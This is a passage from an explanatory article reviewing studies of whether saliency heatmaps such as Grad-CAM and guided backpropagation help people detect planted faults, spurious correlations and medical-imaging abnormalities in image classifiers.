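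Guided backpropagation's score is close to what a method that isn't class-sensitive would be expected to get. If the pictures for a cat and a dog in the same photograph are nearly identical, a worker will tend to give the same answer to both and be right about one of them. Each method had only 90 pictures, with nine ratings each, and the paper gives no margin of error, so the true score may not be below 50%. The experiment shows that multiplying a picture by a Grad-CAM map helps people tell which class the picture is for. It doesn't test whether the highlighted parts led to the network's decision.

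In the second experiment, 54 workers compared pictures from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the workers could not tell from the labels which network was better. The workers rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's from −2 (clearly less reliable) to 2 (clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

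The workers preferred the more accurate network, but this may have been because its pictures looked tidier. Guided backpropagation did almost as well as Guided Grad-CAM, and Nie and colleagues found that the look of its pictures depends mostly on the early convolutional layers, which differ between the two networks. With only one pair of networks, the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of other differences. A stricter test would include a less accurate network that produces cleaner pictures.

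### Planting faults in a network

Researchers can test whether maps reveal faults by creating the faults themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with four kinds of fault:

- **Misleading backgrounds.** They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.
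- **Wrong training labels.** They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images.
- **Lost weights.** They replaced a trained VGG-16's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer.
- **Unfamiliar images.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet.

The maps revealed the misleading backgrounds. For all 15 methods, including guided backpropagation, they closely matched a reference made from the map of the background alone, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98 (1 means identical).

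The other faults were harder to see. A wrongly labelled training image produced much the same map as it did in a network trained with the correct label. As in the earlier randomisation tests, guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the upper layers lost their weights. Its maps of clothing also looked alike whether the network had learned from clothing or from something else, with similarity scores of 0.80 to 0.82.

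Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a neural network that classifies dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the network's labels and heatmaps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

The median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 1, 2 and 1 for networks trained with wrong labels. The testers gave the low ratings mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They also rejected the networks with lost weights and those given unfamiliar breeds because of the predictions, so the maps added little in these cases.

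With misleading backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, so the maps probably made some of them suspicious. But their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the network. The study had no group without maps, so the effect of the maps alone is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might depend less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. Adebayo and colleagues studied only unintended faults, though they note that people can also manipulate heatmaps deliberately.

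### When nobody knows what to look for

The testers' task would be easier if they were told to check the background, but in practice a person inspecting a network may not know that anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much not knowing matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

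The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a network relied on a signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class. In a sound network, fewer than 10% switched.

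The table gives average similarity scores for the tag on the hand X-rays. The first two columns compare each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares a faulty network's maps with a sound network's maps for X-rays without a tag.

| Method | Faulty network, match to the tag | Sound network, match to the tag | No tag, similarity between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
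| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation is the best of the four at marking a tag that the network relies on. It also gives the most false alarms, marking the tag even when the network ignores it. One likely reason is that a printed tag has sharp edges, which guided backpropagation tends to redraw.

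The difference between the first two columns is 0.20 for guided backpropagation and 0.09 for the plain gradient, so the guided map contains some information about the fault. But someone inspecting a single network has no sound copy to compare it with. The comparison is even less helpful for the dog photographs, where guided backpropagation scores 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.81 for the sound one, and the plain gradient matches the tag slightly better for the sound network.

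On X-rays without a tag, the guided maps from the two networks look similar, so they give little warning. The plain gradient's lower score of 0.37 may not be a better warning, since noise alone could explain it. This failure comes partly from looking at the wrong images, because a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues advise people to start with a particular signal they suspect, then make maps of images that contain it, for the class it is linked to.

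None of the four methods reliably revealed a dependence on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Blur has no outline for a map to mark, and if a map highlights the background, the network may have used the objects there rather than the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines. A control group saw only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

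| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, whether or not people had been warned. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the network. TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept, so it suits people who already know what to test.

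The bias in the doctor and nurse case was unusually easy to find. Faces are visible in most pictures of doctors and nurses, the stereotype is familiar, and the researchers could check their suspicion by counting men and women. An unfamiliar scanner setting has none of these advantages. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, which may not correspond to any particular place in the image.

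It is still an open question whether the maps help people find unknown signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this problem and concludes that some may be effective.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

Doctors can mark where a disease is visible on a scan, which gives researchers a reference for judging heatmaps. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common conditions. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, according to the review of earlier work in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

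The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. A coarse map would be expected to do worse on these even if the network had used the right part of the image. Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. A less confident network may not have detected the abnormality at all, so even a perfect map would not mark it. Obvious abnormalities could also be easier both to diagnose and to locate.

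*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) compared eight kinds of heatmap with networks built to locate abnormalities, using one set of chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and another for pneumonia. All eight methods located abnormalities less well than the specialised networks, and each failed at least one of the study's criteria. Five failed a test with randomised weights on the collapsed-lung set, and two failed it on the pneumonia set. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating abnormalities.

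That is sensible advice for finding a disease, but a detection network doesn't show how a separate classifier reached its answer. If a classifier correctly identifies pneumonia but its heatmap highlights the edge of the X-ray, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may have relied on a hospital tag there. In the second case, the disagreement with the radiologist shows what the classifier used. Covering the tag and then the lung, and measuring how the score changes each time, would help show which explanation is right.

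Agreement between a map and a doctor is just as ambiguous. *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods* (Lanfredi, 2022) tested how closely Grad-CAM maps matched eye-tracking records from five radiologists. On one measure, the maps matched the radiologists about as well as the radiologists matched each other. But doctors also look at healthy areas to rule things out, and the comparison didn't separate the maps by disease, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM marked the evidence for a particular diagnosis.

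### Maps in newer clinical systems

Scans made up of many slices are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the abnormality, and none pointed to the abnormality's core. The study relied on a single radiologist and was promoting a different network with its own maps. The result also doesn't show whether the ResNet used the wrong slices or Grad-CAM misrepresented the slices it used.

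Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the difference between plausible and faithful maps of breast MRI scans. In one malignant case, all the class-sensitive methods highlighted the abnormality, so a doctor who saw only that case would have had little reason to prefer Grad-CAM's map or HiResCAM's. But over the whole test set, removing the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the network's confidence faster than removing those that HiResCAM ranked highest. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking of the methods may differ for a more accurate network. Poolpol and colleagues leave the question of how such scores relate to doctors' trust to future work.

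In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanation types they tried, and rated them especially poorly on usefulness for their goals. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the system is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Rescaled Grad-CAM maps don't show confidence either. Other surgeons said that the maps concentrated on the most obvious anatomy and neglected the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

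Satisfaction with a map doesn't show that it helps people find errors, since a surgeon might like a map that hides a fault or dislike one that exposes it. Eshghi and colleagues also note that studies often measure trust in different ways. A more direct test would plant a fault in a network, give some clinicians Grad-CAM maps and others only the predictions, and count how many in each group noticed the fault. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment was similar, but the only heatmaps its participants saw were from SmoothGrad.
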